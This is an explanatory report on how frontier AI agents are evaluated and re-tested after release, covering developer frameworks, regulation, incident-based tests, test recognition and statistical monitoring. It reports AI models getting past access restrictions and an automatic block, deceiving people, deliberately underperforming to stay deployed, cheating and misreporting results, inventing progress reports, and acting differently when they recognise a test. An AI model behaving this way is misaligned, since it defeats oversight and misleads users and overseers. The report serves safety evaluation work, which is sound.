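OpenAI divides its commitments between two documents. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, deals more with timing. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. No update is needed if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules. OpenAI "may" also run lighter tests when it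 updates a model or has reason to believe the risks have changed. The framework covers models in external use. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight.

Events in July and August have made part of this out of date. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would move the main decision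 from release to training. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December.

The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the fourth listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page since May 2024. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, though it may exempt low-risk deployments, such as those to a small group of trusted testers. After each later round of training, it checks whether the new version has become materially more capable. It repeats the full assessment only if it also believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

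For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only when people outside the company can use the model. For automated research and misalignment, it also requires them for "high-risk internal deployments". The company promises "periodic" risk assessments, without giving an interval, once a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. It reviews its Frontier Safety Framework at least once a year. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

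These documents set fewer fixed test dates than they might seem to. The six-month intervals at Anthropic and OpenAI apply to reports, and a new report can use old test results.

### Binding duties and voluntary standards

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules for monitoring a system after release, but they do not apply yet. Providers of "high-risk" systems will have to run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they will also have to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many agents, including most that write software, will fall outside both groups.

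The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the rules, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count, even for a system that keeps learning in use. This exemption lets providers improve a system without repeating the assessment, but its value depends on how well they can predict what the system will learn.

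The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice and follow it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance by other means. OpenAI follows the Code through lighter tests at trigger points and a six-monthly decision about its safety reports. A customer who builds a new scaffold around a provider's model usually has no matching duty, unless the resulting agent counts as high-risk.

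California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to large developers of frontier models since January 2026. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but they decide what counts as substantial and explain this in the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, they must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

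A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty under California's SB 53, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable, depending on which document contains it. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one the law requires. Its safeguards for "Critical" models during development are in its Preparedness Framework, which it says sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. California may therefore find it easier to enforce OpenAI's annual review than its commitments about training.

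Federal guidance in the United States is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, advises organisations to monitor AI systems in use, plan for incidents and changes, and decide how often to review their risks, but it sets no interval. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 but did not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework provides for retesting after deployment.

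### Assessing a company instead of a release

Assessments tied to public releases can miss agents that a company already uses internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead assessed the use of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

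Each company let METR read its internal models' raw chains of thought and provided non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

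In the report, METR asked whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. On motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Based on all three factors, METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one.

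METR is unusually frank about the exercise's limits. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether any others started besides the four that stayed. If METR repeats the exercise on the same terms, the companies with the worst results could leave, and the remaining ones would make the industry look safer than it is. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

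METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected what it wrote. It did not challenge every redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

METR "tentatively" planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. If the time horizon of the best agents doubles every four months, it would have grown more than fourfold in the nearly nine months since the assessment window closed, so the finding that rogue deployments would not be robust may no longer hold. METR has continued to work with individual companies. In November it joined Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in a pilot that has outside assessors work inside OpenAI,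 which OpenAI describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### The case against frequent testing

Thorough assessments take a long time. METR's exercise began in mid-February, and its public report came out in mid-May. On a three-month cycle, the next assessment would have begun before anyone outside had read the report on the last one. The same specialists often design new tests and run old ones, so frequent repeats can also delay tests that measure something new.

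A rushed test can be worse than no test because it is likely to give false reassurance. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, having used the extra time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic's review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. Such omissions mostly make a model look less capable than it is.

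However, under the table's assumptions, lengthening the interval from three months to six raises the necessary margin from 2.4-fold to fourfold, and Anthropic had just acknowledged that it could not predict its margin with confidence. Better tests can justify a longer interval only if they detect danger correspondingly earlier.

Regular reports can also become paperwork that changes no decision. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages. It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. The company would learn very little by running those tests again. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries more broadly that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. She writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to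 undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence for relying on triggers. The company stopped access to its long-running model after failures in internal use, and it slowed training after the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. It did not cite a scheduled test in either case. But both responses depended on someone noticing a problem, and scheduled tests are most useful when nobody has noticed one.

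Developers can test often without running a full assessment each time. Google DeepMind runs checks after each round of training and OpenAI runs lighter evaluations, and both do a deeper assessment when the quick results give cause for concern. The quick tests have to be able to detect a change, which rules out saturated benchmarks.

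## Building new tests from what agents do in use

When an agent fails in real use, its developer can turn the failure into a test and check whether later versions repeat it. The most complete public example is the long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in 2026. On 20 July OpenAI described the process from the first failures to the model's return.

### One full cycle at OpenAI

In May OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The persistence that helps a model with such problems also led to the failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to report the results of an experiment only on an internal chat service. The model was working on a public contest whose entrants are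 asked to post their results openly, and it followed the contest's rules instead. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other entrants had already seen the new technique and used it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was solving. When an automatic check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and said so in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A test that stops after a few steps cannot detect this problem.

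OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

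This is encouraging but thin evidence. OpenAI does not give the number of situations or the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught. It acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original failure, because the model's choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. OpenAI also rated the severity of the misses itself. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but a timeout prevented this. An outside assessor might have rated that miss as more severe, since the good outcome was due to luck.

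OpenAI's most useful claim is that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though it published no figures for this. If the claim holds generally, such tests measure something relevant to safety after release.

### From an incident to a test

Other developers can follow the same cycle if they record the version of the model and scaffold, the agent's instructions, the tools it had and the files as they stood at the time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends versioned logs for this reason. Near misses, such as the command that timed out, also belong in the collection, because a similar action may succeed next time.

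The developer then turns each incident into a repeatable test. Engineers cut the transcript shortly before the failure, restore the files and tools, and let the new version continue from there. They remove details one at a time to find which ones the failure depends on. In the contest case, the cause might be a conflict between the user's instructions and those in a document the agent reads. The rule for failing the test should describe the bad outcome, such as publishing anything outside the permitted channel, because a new version may reach it in a different way.

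Passing one replay is weak evidence that a failure has been fixed. If the old version failed one replay in five, an unchanged version would still pass a single replay 80% of the time. Its chance of passing every replay falls below 5% only with 14 or more replays.

A fix for a single situation can also easily be too narrow, so the developer adds variants that keep the cause and change the rest. The contest case could become a conflict between a manager's email and a company handbook, or between two files of coding rules. Superficial changes add much less. Anthropic's tests for extreme behaviour such as blackmail were many similar variants of three core scenarios. According to company documentation quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed many clear signs of recognising all three as tests. Anthropic decided not to report the full results.

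Some of the tests should stay secret, because agents can find the answers to public ones. BrowseComp is a public benchmark that measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can come across them while searching. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. A developer who keeps part of a test set off the web and out of the training data can compare an agent's results on the two parts. If the agent does much better on the public part, it has probably learned those particular tests rather than the behaviour they are meant to measure.

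Short replays take little enough compute for the developer to run the whole set after every change, including changes to the scaffold and the serving software.

New versions should then reach users in stages, starting with a small group, and the previous version should stay ready for use. It helps to decide beforehand which results will stop the expansion, because the pressure to continue grows once customers are waiting. A rollback takes time, about a day for GPT-4o, and can't undo what an agent has already done, as the contest entrants' use of OpenAI's technique shows. A small first stage limits the number of users but not necessarily the harm, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing.

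### Finding failures that nobody has reported

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for failures users have not reported. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those where the user's mood got worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the cases into themes. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to inspect, and does not train its models to improve users' moods.

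Conversations that went badly were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, without checking first or making a backup. The mistake came to light only when the user replied in surprise. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. Either case would make a good test for an agent.

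Sheahan gives two reasons to trust the judges. First, they reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without any hint of what to look for. Second, on conversations that human experts had labelled, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older o3, and o3 was better than the even older o1. The stronger judges found more of the real problems without raising many false alarms, and their severity ratings were closer to the experts'.

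A doubled rate makes the search more efficient, but most of the selected conversations may still be harmless. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, only 2% of those with unhappy users would. The method also depends on users being unhappy, so it could easily miss a model that flatters them, like the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. An agent that works alone for hours gets few replies that a judge could use to infer the user's mood. Its developer would need other signs of trouble, such as people undoing its work or interrupting its runs.

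Ordinary conversations can also be used to test an unreleased model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies, to forecast how often it would occur in real use. After release, the same graders measured how often it did. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

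The researchers compared these forecasts with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replayed traffic predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13, hardly better than chance. This small sample suggests that prompts collected from past failures are a poor guide to how often a new model will fail. They are more useful for checking whether particular failures have returned.

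Replayed traffic also has weaknesses. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the replay software and the real system caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

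An agent's run can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tool results, using about 120,000 runs from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. When the simulator had no extra resources, an AI judge comparing a simulated run with the real one picked the simulated run as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, the code as it was on the day of that run, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the share to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart.

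Both methods require a company to process people's conversations. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow their data to improve its models. For the forecasting study, it also automatically removed identifying information, left out temporary chats and business accounts, and reported only totals. These protections are sensible, though someone who left the setting on may not expect an AI judge to assess their mood. They also reduce what the tests cover. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded business customers, outside developers' applications and OpenAI's coding agent, where agents do much of their serious work. A company can better protect privacy by rewriting an incident as a fictional case with the same cause, but the test will probably lose some realism.

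Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but there was no similar check for agents.

### Why fixed test sets decay

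A test set loses value as models improve. One reason is saturation, which has already made the longest time horizons hard to measure. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tasks could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to base that view partly on trends, earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

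Tests built from incidents are meant to saturate, because developers fix the agent so that it passes them. They remain useful afterwards because a later update may bring the old failure back. But if two versions both get perfect scores, these tests cannot be used to determine whether one is safer than the other.

The second reason is test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. To measure it, researchers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, count how often a model, without being asked, mentions being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. These methods produce very different results.

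*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The exact figures depend on the method. In one part of the study, every model judged the real-use transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 more natural than those written by other models, so using a different model to write the transcripts can change which model appears best at recognising tests.

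Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation when they had GPT-5.2 classify its own tests and conversations. They also checked how often it wrote in its chain of thought that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In the table, "scheming" means secretly working against the people in charge, and "reward hacking" means getting a good score through an unintended shortcut.

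| What GPT-5.2 was doing | Share it classified as a test when asked | Share in which its reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% |
| Public coding test (SWE-Bench) | 100.00% | 0.000% |
| Private coding test (MonorepoBench) | 99.51% | 0.000% |

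GPT-5.2 recognised the private coding test almost as reliably as the public one, so keeping a test private protects its answers but doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test. The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations lack these features, which is a strong argument for building tests from real use.

The right-hand column shows why a developer cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports UK AI Security Institute results that show the same problem in two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% of runs with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so anyone who counted only those would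 have wrongly concluded that the models were recognising tests less often.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weights models and found that each one's internal activity could be used to tell test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' outputs showed no sign that the model had recognized a test. The strength of the internal signal for a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

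How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the setting. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which was not mainly about safety tests, found that 11 of 15 models showed test recognition in under 5% of runs under every condition. Still, rates have mostly risen over time. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. On an internal Anthropic measure, Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, has the highest figure among the company's recent models. An AI judge concluded that recognition had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

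### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, its covert misbehaviour increased, and it decreased when they inserted such remarks into other reasoning. Hobbhahn also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests less and misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. He cautions that the causes need more work, since suppressing a feature may affect other things too.

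More recently, the blogger peralice (2026) used ordinary prompting in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and models don't normally learn of a test through a blunt announcement.

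Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it believes nothing real is at stake. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, then acted covertly and deliberately underperformed to stay deployed. A developer therefore cannot correct for recognition by assuming test results are always too favourable.

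In other experiments, making tests more realistic had little effect on the results. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester real system prompts, tool definitions and code so that it could build more convincing tests for reward hacking. The share of comparisons in which a judge mistook the test transcript for the real one rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the less realistic tests had not been badly misleading. However, 32.8% is still well below the 50% expected if the judge could not tell tests from real use, so the tested model may have recognised both versions as tests.

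The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the behaviour. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded very differently to the same sentence, so a finding of "no effect" on one model is weak evidence about its successor. For the newest models, it seems safer to assume that recognising a test can change the result until someone has checked. The check is simple in principle, since it only requires running the same task with and without signs of a test and publishing the difference. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving almost no indication of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

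Removing a model's ability to recognize tests is harder than measuring it. In one experiment that Hobbhahn describes, researchers filtered examples that mentioned tests out of the training data, but recognition still increased during training. He worries that any method may just make recognition less visible. More realistic tests help, but they have to fit the model's beliefs, including its false ones. One OpenAI model did not believe that its successor in a test scenario could exist, because it expected the next model to have a different name. The testers had to rewrite the scenario until the model found it plausible.

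### Failures that have not happened yet

Tests built from past failures can miss failures that nobody has seen yet. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, so no incident record before OpenAI's long-running model could have included an agent that spent an hour getting past one. A more capable agent can reach situations its predecessors never did, and people will give it tasks that don't appear in old traffic. Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to a sudden jump in model capabilities.

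A fix can also remove the familiar form of a problem and leave other forms in place. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Some of the transcripts the grader marked as cheating looked so honest that the author first suspected a fault in the grader, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions. On a separate task not designed as a trap, it exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Fable 5.2 seemed to the author to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5.

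Replays will also miss most very rare failures, as any test of a feasible size does. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards, but this works only if somebody can guess which conversations are risky. Developers cannot wait for the worst outcomes to happen before building tests for them, so they still need invented scenarios, including some that a capable model will probably recognise as tests.

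## Telling a real change in behaviour from noise

If an agent misbehaves in 1% of its test runs in March and 2% in September, it may have become worse, or the difference may come from the measurement. An unchanged agent gets slightly different results each time, and the developer may also have replaced some of the tasks, moved the tests to other machines or brought in new graders since March.

### Variation between identical runs

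A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, and an agent builds on its own earlier choices, so a small difference near the start of a run can lead to a very different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve configurations, each for ten rounds on the same 500 software problems. Although each configuration stayed the same, the share of problems it solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst rounds. Turning off the deliberate randomness didn't remove the variation, because the software that runs the model also introduces some.

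The machines that run a test can also change an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model scored 6 points higher on one set of tasks with no limits on computing resources than with the strictest limits. Under strict limits, the test software stopped some runs that briefly used too much memory. Looser limits also let the agent use tools that needed more resources. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

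### How many runs a comparison needs

A developer who wants to detect a rise in bad behaviour from 1% to 2% has to choose two error rates. The usual choice is a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard approximation for the number of independent runs in each round is

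*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the developer needs 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs in each round, and would expect about 23 bad runs in the first round and 46 in the second. With only 500 runs in each round, the developer would expect 5 and 10 bad runs, and would miss the rise about three times out of four.

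| Change in the rate of bad behaviour | Runs needed in each round |
|---|---:|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 1%, but distinguishing 1% from 2% takes nearly eight times as many runs in each round. Tests built from a few templates need even more runs because their results are not independent. Using the same scenarios in both rounds recovers some of the lost precision, since an unusually hard scenario affects both scores.

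### Testing every week without constant false alarms

At the 5% significance level, a single test of an unchanged agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests every week and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test then uses a level of about 0.1%, which raises the number of runs needed in each round from 2,300 to about 5,000.

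A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, often takes fewer resources. The developer calculates the mean and standard deviation of past results and sets an alarm for any new result more than, say, three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose an agent with a known failure rate of 1% does 500 test runs a week. The mean is 5 failures, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2, and the upper limit is about 11.7, so 12 failures trigger an alarm. An unchanged agent would trigger a false alarm about once in 190 weeks. If the failure rate rose to 2%, the chance of an alarm would be about 30% each week, and detection would take a little over three weeks on average.

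A sequential test adds up evidence over time instead of judging each week separately. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends such methods for deployed models. The developer keeps a running measure of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

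One way to test for a change works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1 and grows or shrinks after each result, depending on whether the result looks like a change. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the stake after every run and stop at any time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared this method with an ordinary test repeated after every new result, using two sets of scores from an AI grader that had not changed. The ordinary test gave false alarms in 75% of the simulated monitoring periods on one set and 67% on the other, while the betting method gave them in about 3%.

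All these methods need a baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes simulations of agents that learned from each other as facts in their environment changed. A chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms about legitimate learning. A chart whose baseline moved with recent results avoided these false alarms and caught an agent that turned bad suddenly, but it often missed one that turned bad slowly. A developer can keep both charts and investigate when only the fixed one raises an alarm. Google DeepMind's rule of comparing each version with the last fully assessed one similarly protects against slow change.

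### When the tasks change

Correcting or replacing tasks in a test set can change an agent's score even if the agent has stayed the same. Developers still have good reasons to revise test sets. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much estimates can change when the task set is revised. METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, removing 15 old tasks and correcting 53 others. Its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new estimates mostly lay within the old confidence intervals, but comparing GPT-5's new estimate with GPT-4's old one would mix results from two different task sets.

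A developer that changes its test tasks should run the old agent on the new tasks too, which is possible only if that agent is still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A developer that plans to retest should therefore keep the assessed version of the model and scaffold, and the original test software. It should also keep the raw results so that it can recalculate old scores after a change in the analysis, such as METR's correction in March.

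### How new reviewers hid an improvement

Human graders differ in strictness, so a change of graders can look like a change in the agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of interviews held between March and August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as conversation structure, delays and audio quality, and the study combined these scores into one index.

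Reviewer A scored every batch alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took over about half of each later batch. B's scores for the same batches were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The raw average of the index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for the difference between the reviewers and smoothing the results, Zhang and Esposito found that the index had risen by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

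The adjustment treats each average as the sum of the agent's real performance, the reviewers' strictness and noise:

observed change = real change + (change in B's share × B's strictness) + noise

Between 9 May and 10 August, reviewer B's share of the scoring rose from zero to 43%. Because B scored 0.79 lower than A, this lowered the raw average by 0.34 (0.43 × 0.79). The raw average therefore rose by only 0.13, although the improvement after adjusting for reviewer was 0.48. This calculation was possible because both reviewers scored part of the same batches. If B had replaced A outright, nobody could have separated the new reviewer's effect on the scores from a change in the agent.

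Two other findings support the improvement. A's scores alone rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, and candidates' support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. However, the mix of candidates also changed, and the recordings contain no information to correct for this. Progress was also uneven, with the estimated rate of critical failures rising from 2.8% to 6.3% in May before falling to 2.5% in August.

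Reviewer B was much harsher than Reviewer A about delays, nearly agreed with A about conversation structure, and reported fewer critical failures, so a single correction for strictness would not have been enough. Reviewers need to judge some of the same cases for each kind of behaviour that matters, especially the rare and serious kinds.

The agent's performance also changed between recorded releases. micro1 logged three releases that affected the agent's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came around 1 June. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the cause was an unlogged change in settings, a silent update by the model's supplier or different candidates. A developer that retested only after its own releases would have missed this jump.

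The study used the size of these unexplained movements to estimate how quickly an evaluation loses its value. If *P* is the uncertainty (variance) at the last evaluation and *q* is the variance that each week adds, the standard deviation of the forecast after *h* weeks is √(*P* + *qh*). For this agent, the standard deviation reached 0.20 after about five weeks, which equals the largest change seen around a release. The plausible range is 1 to 21 weeks, and the estimate depends on a few sudden jumps, so five weeks is not a general rule. Other companies can use the method to estimate a figure for their own agents.

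### Anchor items

A company's AI grader may be replaced overnight, with no period in which both versions score the same work. The company can still compare the versions by using anchor items, a fixed set of transcripts that the current grader scores again in every round. Because the transcripts never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. Suppose the grader flagged 10 of 200 anchors in March and flags 20 of the same 200 in September. A doubling in the agent's apparent failure rate over the same period could then be entirely due to the grader.

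Li tested this with answers and summaries that people had already rated. Replacing one Gemini model with another as the grader raised most scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regraded after every five new items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 simulations on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 anchors and one regraded after every twenty new items, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 on each. A modest change in the grader will usually go unnoticed unless there are many anchors and they are checked often.

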